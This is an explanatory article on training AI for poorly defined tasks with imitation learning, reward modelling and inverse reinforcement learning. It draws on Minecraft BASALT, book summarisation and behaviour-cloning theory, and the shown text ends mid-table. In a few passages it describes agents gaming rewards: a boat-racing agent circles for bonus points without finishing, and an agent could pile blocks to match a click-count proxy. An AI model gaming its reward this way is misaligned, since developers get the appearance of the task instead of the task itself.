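# Imitation, Reward Modelling or Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Which Trains AI Most Efficiently on Poorly Defined Tasks

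## Poorly defined tasks and three ways to train on them

In machine learning, a poorly defined task is one for which no available program can reliably score the result, though people can often recognise a good one. Examples include writing a useful summary and building a house that suits its street. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to improve an AI system by trial and error, needs a score for the system's attempts, so developers have to convey the goal another way. Three families of methods do this using information from people. Imitation learning trains the system to act as a demonstrator does. Reward modelling learns a scoring rule from people's judgements, then trains the system to score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from demonstrations a scoring rule that would explain them.

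### A house that no program can mark

A much-used example comes from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest around four Minecraft tasks that they expected to be hard to score with a formula. One of them, BuildVillageHouse, puts the agent (the AI player) in a village with a stock of building materials. The agent must build itself a new house in the style of the others without damaging the village. Entrants received a plain-English description of the task and a copy of the game, but no reward function, which is a rule that scores an attempt, or a step of it, with higher numbers for better performance. To rank the entries, human judges read the same description, watched videos of two agents and picked the one that had done better. In *Self-Improving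 Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in October 2026 that no learned system had solved BuildVillageHouse, though people managed it every time.

A program could check parts of the job, such as how many blocks were used or whether there is a door. Style is much harder to check, because a rule would have to cover every kind of village the game can generate, and someone would have to decide whether flattening a neighbour's vegetable patch counts as damage. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) tried some substitute measures in *BEDD*, a dataset of people doing the contest's tasks. They counted right mouse clicks, a rough proxy for blocks placed, and found around 180 per house. An agent could match that count by piling 180 blocks in a heap. They suggest watching such numbers during training but warn against training on them, because an agent can easily exploit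 them.

Other building tasks in the same game have an exact test. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents build things that have to work. Each task comes with a script that triggers the finished build, for instance by pressing a button, records the state of the world at every tick of the game clock, and uses the record to decide whether the build passes. The script replaces loose words with tolerances, so "simultaneous" can mean within one tick. It works like a unit test in programming, which is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. A program that checks correctness exactly is called a verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives exact matches and unit tests as the usual checks for mathematics and programming. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the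 vast majority of real-world tasks cannot be checked this way.

Many tasks fall between the two, and effort can make them better defined. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checks for 723 Minecraft building instructions that have no single right answer, such as "Build an arch bridge." One check searches outward from ground level to confirm that every block connects to the ground. Another simulates the forces in the structure and compares its highest stress, σ_max, with the highest stress in a reference design, σ_ref. The stability score is min(1, σ_ref / σ_max), so a bridge with twice the reference stress scores one half. Even a "creative" request for an asymmetrical building has an automatic check, which compares the structure with its mirror image. These rules cover what an engineer cares about, but they don't measure whether the bridge looks right in its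 valley.

A scoring rule can leave out most of what a task is meant to achieve. Another of the contest's tasks asks for a beautiful waterfall and a picture of it from a spot with a nice view. To score agents objectively, Ryu and colleagues counted a success when the agent had placed the water and the waterfall was in view in the last frame. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't measure beauty. Using human judges on the same task, Milani and colleagues found that one leading entry made waterfalls about as often as people did but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures, which a yes-or-no check would have missed.

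A rubric is a compromise between a verifier and a human judge. Developers break quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work, though one that depends strongly on the judge. So whether a task is poorly defined depends partly on the programs available and on how much work has gone into writing rules for it.

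### The vocabulary, by way of the house

A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the house task, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are key presses and mouse movements, which the agent chooses 20 times a second. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, from the agent's arrival in the village to the end of the episode. The number of decisions in a trajectory is its horizon, H. Human players took 391 seconds per house on average, which makes H about 7,800. The 2022 contest allowed 12 minutes, or 14,400 decisions (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). A rollout is a trajectory that the policy produces during training, rather than one recorded from a person.

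The same words fit a language model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The world responds to each action by adding that token to the text. If x is the prompt and y an answer of m tokens, the policy gives the answer the probability

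π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁),

and the horizon is m. Every part of the usual decision problem is present except the reward, which developers have to construct from data.

### Two questions that separate the methods

Two questions sort the three families: what do people supply, and does the method learn a reward function on the way to the policy?

In imitation learning, people supply demonstrations, and the method learns no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning on recorded play, where the model learns to predict which keys the player pressed from what was on the screen. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the demonstrations are answers written by a person or a stronger model.

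In reward modelling, people judge trajectories, most often by choosing the better of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran three processes at the same time. A policy produced trajectories and trained to maximise the reward that a neural network currently predicted, a person compared pairs of short clips from those trajectories, and the network adjusted its reward function to fit the comparisons so far.

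Like imitation, IRL takes demonstrations, but it learns a reward from them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains an expert's trajectories, given a decision process with its reward removed. For the house, that means inferring from the recordings that players care about matching the neighbours' walls, and then training a policy on that aim.

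| Method | What people supply | Is a reward learned? | For the village house | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | No | Copy the players' key presses | Fine-tune on written answers |
| Reward modelling | Judgements, usually comparisons | Yes | Predict which of two houses a judge would prefer, then build to please the prediction | Predict which of two answers a reader would prefer, then train on the prediction |
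| IRL | Demonstrations | Yes | Infer what the players were trying to achieve, then build for that | Infer a reward from written answers, then train on it |

The literature does not separate these methods as cleanly as the table does. Many authors class IRL as a form of imitation, with some reason. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the only goal is to match the expert, the inferred reward is just a means to that end. In the 2022 contest, a team called KAIROS built its entry on an algorithm named IQ-Learn, which Milani and colleagues call imitation learning, while Ryu and colleagues list the same entry as inverse reinforcement learning. The entry also learned a reward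 from comparisons, so it arguably belongs in all three rows of the table.

Mixtures like that are common, so the rows are better read as components than as complete systems. For example, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games using both preferences and demonstrations.

Sun and van der Schaar use "IRL" more broadly, for building reward models from human data in general, including comparisons. "Reward learning" is a clearer term for reward modelling and IRL together, and leaves "IRL" for inference from demonstrations. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, use comparisons to adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model. DPO belongs with reward modelling in terms of its data, and Sun and van der Schaar also group it there, among the methods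 that learn a reward.

IRL is the older of the two reward-learning ideas. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for inferring a reward from observed behaviour, but they immediately met the problem that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons because they wanted to train on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. Researchers then applied both approaches to language. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise by imitating human summaries and then learning from comparisons between summaries. Shah and colleagues presented this result as a template for fuzzy tasks. By October 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human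 Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) could describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning on a reward model as the standard process, and it used the mathematics of IRL to connect the two stages.

### Four measures of efficiency

Efficiency on a poorly defined task has at least four meanings. The first is human effort, which is better measured by the hours people spend demonstrating or judging than by the number of labels. In the *BEDD* data, 778 house-building demonstrations took 85 hours, or about six and a half minutes each, and 731 comparisons of house-building videos took 76 hours, or a little over six minutes each. The judges were ranking finished agents, and they also answered extra questions and wrote down their reasons, so a simpler set-up would take less time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and needed three to five seconds for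 each answer.

Interaction is the amount of practice the policy needs at the task, measured in steps, rollouts or hours of play. Behaviour cloning on recordings needs none. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward can need hundreds or thousands of hours, which matters a lot if the task involves a physical robot or a slow game. A language model practises by writing text, so its interaction requires little beyond the computing that generates the text.

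Compute is the processing that all of the training consumes, including any reward model and the rollouts.

Robustness is how well a method performs when conditions change or when training optimises hard for a learned reward. A method can be robust in one of these ways and not the other. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward still defines the goal. But hard optimisation can exploit gaps in a reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that trained on the score of a boat-racing game and learned to circle forever collecting bonus items without finishing the race. People had written that score by hand, but a learned reward can have similar gaps, whereas a policy that only copies demonstrations has no score to exploit.

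A method can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. Mirror, the system that Ryu and colleagues built, learns from videos of human play without any record of the keys pressed. It needed only five hours of practice in the game to beat the other learned systems on the two easier contest tasks. But it relied on a video model trained on about 2,900 hours of recorded human play, and that training took about 4,700 hours on H200 chips, a type of data-centre processor. Ryu and colleagues also give figures for two earlier Minecraft agents. VPT learned from about 2,000 hours of recordings by paid players and then practised for about 230,000 hours. Dreamer V3 practised for only 1,400 hours, but its developers had to design a reward by hand and simplify the controls. The tasks differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the three systems, but they show how much projects in a single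 game can differ in their use of recordings, practice and developers' work.

The most efficient method depends on which resource is scarce. BASALT emphasised human feedback, while a sister competition, MineRL Diamond, supplied reward functions and limited the agents' interaction with the game. The first rough limits for BASALT were $100 of compute and five hours of human feedback per task. In 2022 the organisers retrained the finalists' agents for up to four days on a single graphics card, with at most ten hours of feedback. A method that needs fifty hours of comparisons to perform well is no use under that rule, however little interaction with the game it needs. A team with a hundred hours of recorded play and no simulator may likewise need a different method from a team with a fast simulator and one expert available for an afternoon.

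## First step: find out whether people can demonstrate the task or only judge it

Imitation learning and IRL need someone who can do the task at least passably. Reward modelling needs someone who can tell a better attempt from a worse one. People may have one, both or neither of these abilities, and this limits which methods can be used, regardless of their efficiency.

### Four cases

| Can people demonstrate the task? | Can they judge attempts? | Example | Methods that remain |
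|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Summarising a forum post | All three, alone or combined |
| Yes | No | Merging into traffic at exactly the right speed | Imitation learning and IRL |
| No | Yes | Steering a robot arm with many joints | Reward modelling |
| No | No | Releasing a new gene into an ecosystem | None, unless people get help with judging or split the task up |

People can both write and judge summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues used both kinds of data in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The village house is also a task that people can both demonstrate and judge.

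When people can demonstrate a task but not judge it, the options are often too similar to tell apart. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, imagine a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. The question that splits this range most evenly is whether 24.9 is better than 25.1. Nobody could answer that, but most drivers could show the car how they merge. The same drivers could probably choose between 20 and 30, so a task can move from one row of the table to another as the differences between options get smaller.

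People who can demonstrate a task may not demonstrate what they want. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do. A car that copied these people's driving perfectly would therefore be more aggressive than they want.

Palan and colleagues also found the opposite case, where people can judge a task but not demonstrate it. Many of their participants struggled to steer a seven-jointed robot arm from a keyboard, but they could still watch two movements and pick the one they preferred. Christiano and colleagues' simulated backflip is a clearer example, because nobody had to demonstrate one.

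Some inputs, such as corrections, fall between demonstrating and judging. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person can guide the arm through the whole job, push it when the leg is at the wrong angle, or rank several attempts. A push takes less skill than a full demonstration because the robot does the rest of the movement.

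### The argument for relying on judgement

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the best-known case for reward modelling. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can learn what a user intends to a sufficiently high accuracy.
2. For many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.
3. Reinforcement learning can work out which actions led to a good outcome, so the user doesn't have to.
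4. Therefore users can train agents on tasks that they could not do themselves.

Leike and colleagues support the claim about intentions by pointing out that most people learn to read what others want, and that machine learning already handles fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog, given enough labelled examples. They also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. This function gives a reward only while the history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. The proof is sound but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that a model could learn this function from a practical number of judgements.

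The claim about reinforcement learning concerns credit assignment, the problem of tracing a result back to the actions that caused it. A demonstrator has to solve this problem by knowing which moves lead to a good house, whereas a judge only has to look at the house. This is also why Leike and colleagues expect demonstrations to limit performance. An agent that follows a person's behaviour typically does not become much better than that person.

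The argument depends mostly on evaluation being easier than production, a difference researchers also call the generation–verification gap. Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a person who can judge the answer must already know it and could have supplied it. They add that the exception disappears if the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one.

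They also draw an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. The analogy is suggestive, but checking a trip is exact, whereas a person who looks at a house for a minute may like it and miss a hole in the roof.

Nor does easier always mean quicker. In the *BEDD* timings, judging a pair of houses saved skill but very little time.

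### When nobody can judge the result unaided

For tasks that people can neither do nor judge, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people to judge harder ones. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so developers first use ordinary reward modelling to train other agents on narrower tasks, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. The user judges each novel using these agents' reports, and those judgements train the novel-writing agent. That agent could later help people to judge even harder tasks.

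This works only if each helper's job is simpler than the job it helps to judge. The helpers must also check every aspect that matters, because the next agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues left open whether small errors by the helpers would grow from one round to the next.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried a version of the idea on whole novels. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and a little over one more to summarise it. Anyone comparing two summaries would have had to read the book too, so judging would have saved less than a tenth of the time needed to read the book and write a summary.

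They solved this by cutting each book into passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised each passage, then summarised the joined-up summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. Labellers first wrote example summaries and later compared pairs of summaries written by the model. At the higher levels, labellers checked a summary against the shorter summaries below it, without reading the book. Summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

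Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, with two labellers reading each book in full. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and over 15% scored five, which matched some human summaries. The model's average score was still well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarised the request as a proposal of marriage.

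The errors did build up. Labellers agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so the training data got worse towards the top of the tree. Training on all levels brought no improvement over training on the first part of each book, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not determine why. Splitting the task made judging practical, but it also meant that judges could not see what the lower levels had left out. Models can now process a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting it, but a labeller still needs 12 hours to read it.

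### Demonstrations and comparisons as noisy choices

If people can both demonstrate and judge, a project has to decide how to divide their time. That calls for a common way of reading the two kinds of data, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, C, by someone who tends to pick options with a higher reward but sometimes slips. When the options are trajectories, the probability of choosing c is

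P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

In a comparison, C contains only two trajectories, and the probability of choosing either one depends only on β times the difference between their rewards. If that product is 0, the person is guessing. If it is about 1.39, the person picks the better trajectory 80% of the time.

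In a demonstration, C holds every trajectory the person could have produced, so a single choice can rule out many possible rewards. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one around the rug, we learn that they want the robot to keep off the rug, but nothing about the goal. If they instead demonstrate a path around the rug to the goal, we learn about both the rug and the goal.

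The weakness of a demonstration is that nobody records what else the person could have done, so the learning program has to assume it. If the program assumes that a participant using a keyboard could have moved the arm in a smooth curve, it will treat the jerky movement as a preference.

### Information per minute

Suppose a task allows 1,024 trajectories, and the learner initially assigns each an equal probability of being the best. A flawless demonstration picks one of them, so it provides at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit.

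If the demonstration takes 20 minutes and a comparison takes one, 20 perfect comparisons fit into the same time and could carry up to 20 bits. This can exceed 10 because comparisons can also reveal how the other trajectories rank. But judges make mistakes. If each answer is right with probability p, a comparison carries at most

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

If judges are right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), each comparison carries about 0.28 bits, so 20 comparisons carry about 5.6 bits, less than the demonstration. The 20 comparisons carry as much information as the demonstration when judges are right about 89% of the time.

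This calculation depends on assumptions that real projects rarely meet. The demonstration must be flawless, the comparisons must be independent, and each comparison must split the remaining possibilities evenly. An even split is possible only if trajectories share features, so that one answer about rugs applies to every path that crosses a rug. Without shared features, each comparison eliminates only one trajectory, so finding the best of 1,024 takes 1,023 comparisons.

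*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations do. This is because a demonstration gives information only about alternatives with the same starting point, while a comparison can pair any two trajectories. But the result concerns comparisons across the whole space of trajectories and doesn't count the labour. Comparing all 523,776 pairs of 1,024 trajectories would take more than 8,700 hours at a minute each.

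Wu and colleagues timed labellers writing and comparing summaries of single passages. Reading took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes and making a comparison 1.5 minutes, so a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a lone comparison 4. When labellers compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, they shared the reading time across three comparisons, and the measured time fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison. These comparisons were not independent. Three summaries have only six possible orders, so the three answers together carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

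Wu and colleagues estimated that a comparison yielded less than one bit, while a demonstration, in this case a written summary, potentially yielded thousands. Yet once the model had learned from 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, further comparisons helped about as much as further demonstrations, and later helped more. This is probably because most of the bits in a summary record choices of wording that hardly affect its quality, while a comparison concerns only quality. The calculation can therefore show how errors and time affect each kind of data, but it can't predict which will train the better policy.

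### Demonstrations first, then questions

Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of data to collect first, using simulated grid worlds where the program could request whichever kind it expected to narrow down the reward more. Demonstrations were more useful to request at the start, when the program knew little, while comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustment.

Palan and colleagues built this order into a method called DemPref. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the gripper's distance from the goal and its height above the table. It uses demonstrations to estimate the weights roughly, then generates pairs of trajectories for the person to choose between and updates the weights after each choice. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 choices gave as good an estimate as 30 choices alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 with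 a robot arm. But with the arm, where good demonstrations were hard to produce, three demonstrations gave a worse result than one.

Palan and colleagues then tested the method with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained the arm with both Bayesian IRL and DemPref. They gave five demonstrations for Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability for each possible reward, and one demonstration and answers to 15 questions for DemPref. Palan and colleagues had chosen these numbers so that both methods did about equally well with a simulated user.

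Participants then watched both versions in a changed layout. They favoured DemPref when asked which robot did the task better and which system they would rather use again (p = 0.02 on both questions; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty). They did not rate it as significantly easier to use. Training took about 30 minutes of a person's time, and several people complained that the computer took 45 seconds to prepare each question.

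The IRL version did surprisingly badly. In many cases the arm never reached for the goal because the inferred reward put so much weight on avoiding the block. This is good evidence that a few questions can make up for clumsy demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for comparisons in general, because the researchers didn't test comparisons without a demonstration and used only one task, with features they had picked in advance.

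Bıyık and colleagues improved the questions. The earlier version of DemPref looked for pairs where the program could not predict the answer. By that rule, two identical clips make an ideal question. Their replacement subtracts the person's own uncertainty:

information gained = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty in giving it.

For two identical clips, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the program can't predict the answer but the person finds it obvious, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the person is 80% reliable, it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, as before. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found the new questions significantly easier.

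They also proved that, under their model of human choice, collecting demonstrations before asking questions never yields less information than the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is collected, but the program can use an earlier one to choose more informative questions. If each question takes time or another resource, the program should stop once no question is informative enough to justify using it.

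### How well people give each kind of feedback

Recent studies have looked at more types of feedback, but many of them count labels or money rather than the time people spend, which a project would want to know. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types in ten simulated environments, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations at once, generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Programs generated all of this feedback from a known reward, so the ranking shows what each type can convey but not how long a person would need to give it.

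People are less consistent than those programs. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories and often gave different ratings to ones with nearly the same true score. Despite this noise, policies trained on their ratings for a simple reaching task were only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites price estimates for language tasks of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison, a much smaller difference than the threefold one in Wu and colleagues' timings. With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons did better, often with most of the budget spent on comparisons.

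Because the figures vary this much between tasks, a small pilot is more informative than an average taken from other tasks. A few people are timed as they attempt the task, and two others independently compare the same pairs of attempts. If the judges' errors are independent and each judge is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Wu and colleagues' labellers agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons between the model's book summaries, which would imply that each was right about 89% of the time. Agreement of 58% would imply an accuracy of only 70%, and gaining one bit would then take more than eight comparisons.

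Labellers can also agree closely because they share a mistake. If they simply preferred longer summaries, they would agree with one another and teach the model to write as much as the limit allows. Wu and colleagues therefore told their labellers to judge each summary in relation to its length.

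## Imitating demonstrations: the procedure and how much data it needs

If people can demonstrate a task reasonably well, behaviour cloning is the simplest method to try. The number of demonstrations it needs is less clear, and the standard answer changed in 2024.

### Behaviour cloning, step by step

For the village house, the procedure runs as follows:

1. People play the task n times, while a program records each situation s and the action a that the player took.
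2. The developers choose a policy class, Π, which is the set of policies that training could produce. In practice this is a neural network with every setting its weights can take.
3. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the total log-probability of the recorded actions, Σ log π(a | s), summed over every decision in every trajectory.
4. Training stops when the policy no longer gets better at predicting demonstrations that the developers held back.
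5. The policy plays the task itself, and people or a test score the results.

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes. An action the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds −0.1 to the total, while one it gave 0.01 adds −4.6. This objective is called the log loss.

The last step matters because the held-back demonstrations contain only situations that the players reached. A policy can predict the players' actions in those situations well and still play badly, for instance because it has learned the wrong cues.

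Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same procedure to maximise the log-probability of the written answers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats all next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, so results about one often apply to the other.

### How small errors compound

A policy cloned from perfect demonstrations has never seen how to recover from a mistake, such as letting a car drift to the edge of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this can make the policy's losses grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

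Suppose each of H decisions earns up to one point, and the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator reaches. The worst-case bound then takes three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in situations that the demonstrator also reaches. The chance that the first mistake comes at step h is therefore at most εₕ, the policy's error rate at that step.
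2. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. At worst it loses all the remaining points, which is at most H.
3. Adding up the steps gives a loss of at most H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H · Hε = H²ε.

With H = 100 and a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 points, which is all the available reward. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and the first one loses all the remaining reward, the expected loss is about 37 points, so the bound is loose in this example. But on some problems a cloned policy's loss does grow with H².

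For a house with about 7,800 decisions, the bound gives no guarantee unless the policy errs less than once per house on average. No policy is likely to copy human key presses that closely. But the bound doesn't account for the fact that most wrong key presses do little harm, since a player can usually remove a misplaced block.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting labels in the situations where the learner ends up. Their method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

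1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.
5. Keep whichever policy does best in validation.

Let u be the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that a policy with error rate ε in *its own* situations loses at most uHε. The argument starts with the expert playing the whole task, then has the policy play the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds one decision by the policy, followed by the expert, so it adds a loss of at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. There are H such changes.

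If the learner loses at most one point while recovering from a mistake, the bound in the earlier example falls from 100 points to 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as H, and the bound is H²ε again.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Extra laps by this person did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled situations per round. With this method, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

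In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but DAgger collected the expert's labels for those situations, and later policies learned to escape. With them, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy's previous prediction is only a small part of its next input. DAgger raised accuracy on that task from 83.6% to 85.5%.

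The drawback is that an expert has to label the policy's attempts. The Mario expert was a planning program, which could supply as many labels as needed. For the village house, a person would have to watch the policy's attempt and say which keys they would have pressed, about 7,800 times per attempt, without controlling what happened next.

### Why cloning can need less data than the old bound suggests

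For more than a decade, the H² bound was the main theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under some common assumptions the horizon does not matter in this way. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning with the log loss satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

In this formula:

- π\* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the clone.
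- J is the total reward that a policy earns on average, so the left-hand side is the clone's shortfall, known as its regret.
- R is the largest total reward that one trajectory can earn.
- |Π| is the number of policies in the class.
- n is the number of demonstrations.

The regret is therefore of order R log|Π| / n, which does not depend separately on H. Suppose an attempt gets a single score between 0 and 1, the class holds a million policies and δ is 0.05. The right-hand side is then about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, whether an attempt takes 100 decisions or 10,000. This suits poorly defined tasks, where people often give one verdict on the whole attempt. If every decision can earn a point, R equals H, and the regret grows in proportion to H rather than H².

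The old bound is still correct, but it is based on the error rate per decision, which doesn't show how the errors are spread across trajectories. A 1% error rate over 100 decisions could mean that nearly every trajectory contains one mistake, or that the policy is wrong throughout 1% of trajectories and perfect in the rest. In the second case, the policy loses at most 1% of the reward.

Foster and colleagues instead tracked the chance that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a trajectory. The regret is at most R times that chance. The chance is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because both visit the same situations until they first disagree. Log loss is well suited to limiting this chance, because the log-probabilities of the choices in a demonstration add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Cloning therefore picks the policy that makes the n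 complete demonstrations most likely, and standard statistical results limit its error on complete trajectories.

The result has three conditions. The expert must be deterministic, meaning they always act the same way in the same situation. The policy class must contain the expert's policy. The policy must also share parameters across steps, as a neural network does when it uses the same weights for every decision. If each step has its own policy, log|Π| grows with H, so the bound on the data needed depends on the horizon again.

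Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better on every problem, even if mistakes are easy to recover from. DAgger can still help on particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first decision is very hard to copy but easy to correct at the next step. Cloning has to learn the hard decision, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction.

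### What the experiments tested

To check the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions and scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1. As the horizon grew, regret hardly changed in Walker2d but fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer trajectories contain more examples to learn from.

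Regret did rise with the horizon in a third task, where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences need a more complicated policy, so the class of policies has to grow too. The same effect was weaker in a simple driving game.

These tests support the theorem but not its assumptions, because the experts met two conditions that people don't. The clones had the same architecture as the experts, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert, and in Walker2d and BeamRider the researchers forced the experts to be deterministic.

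The size of the policy class is another practical problem. With the 778 recorded houses in *BEDD*, the formula guarantees a regret of 0.1 only for a class of about 400 policies, far fewer than any neural network can represent. For such networks, theorists replace |Π| with other measures of complexity, but the result is still more useful for showing how data needs grow than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

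### When the expert varies, slips or can't be copied

Two people will build different houses in the same village, and one person may build differently on different days. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary like this (stochastic experts), regret falls as 1/√n. The table compares the cases, where L is log|Π|, and omits constants and slowly growing factors.

| Expert and policy class | Regret when an attempt earns at most R in total | Regret when each decision can earn a point |
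|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | R · L / n | H · L / n |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy at each step (L for one step) | H · R · L / n | H² · L / n |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | R · √(L / n) | H · √(L / n) |

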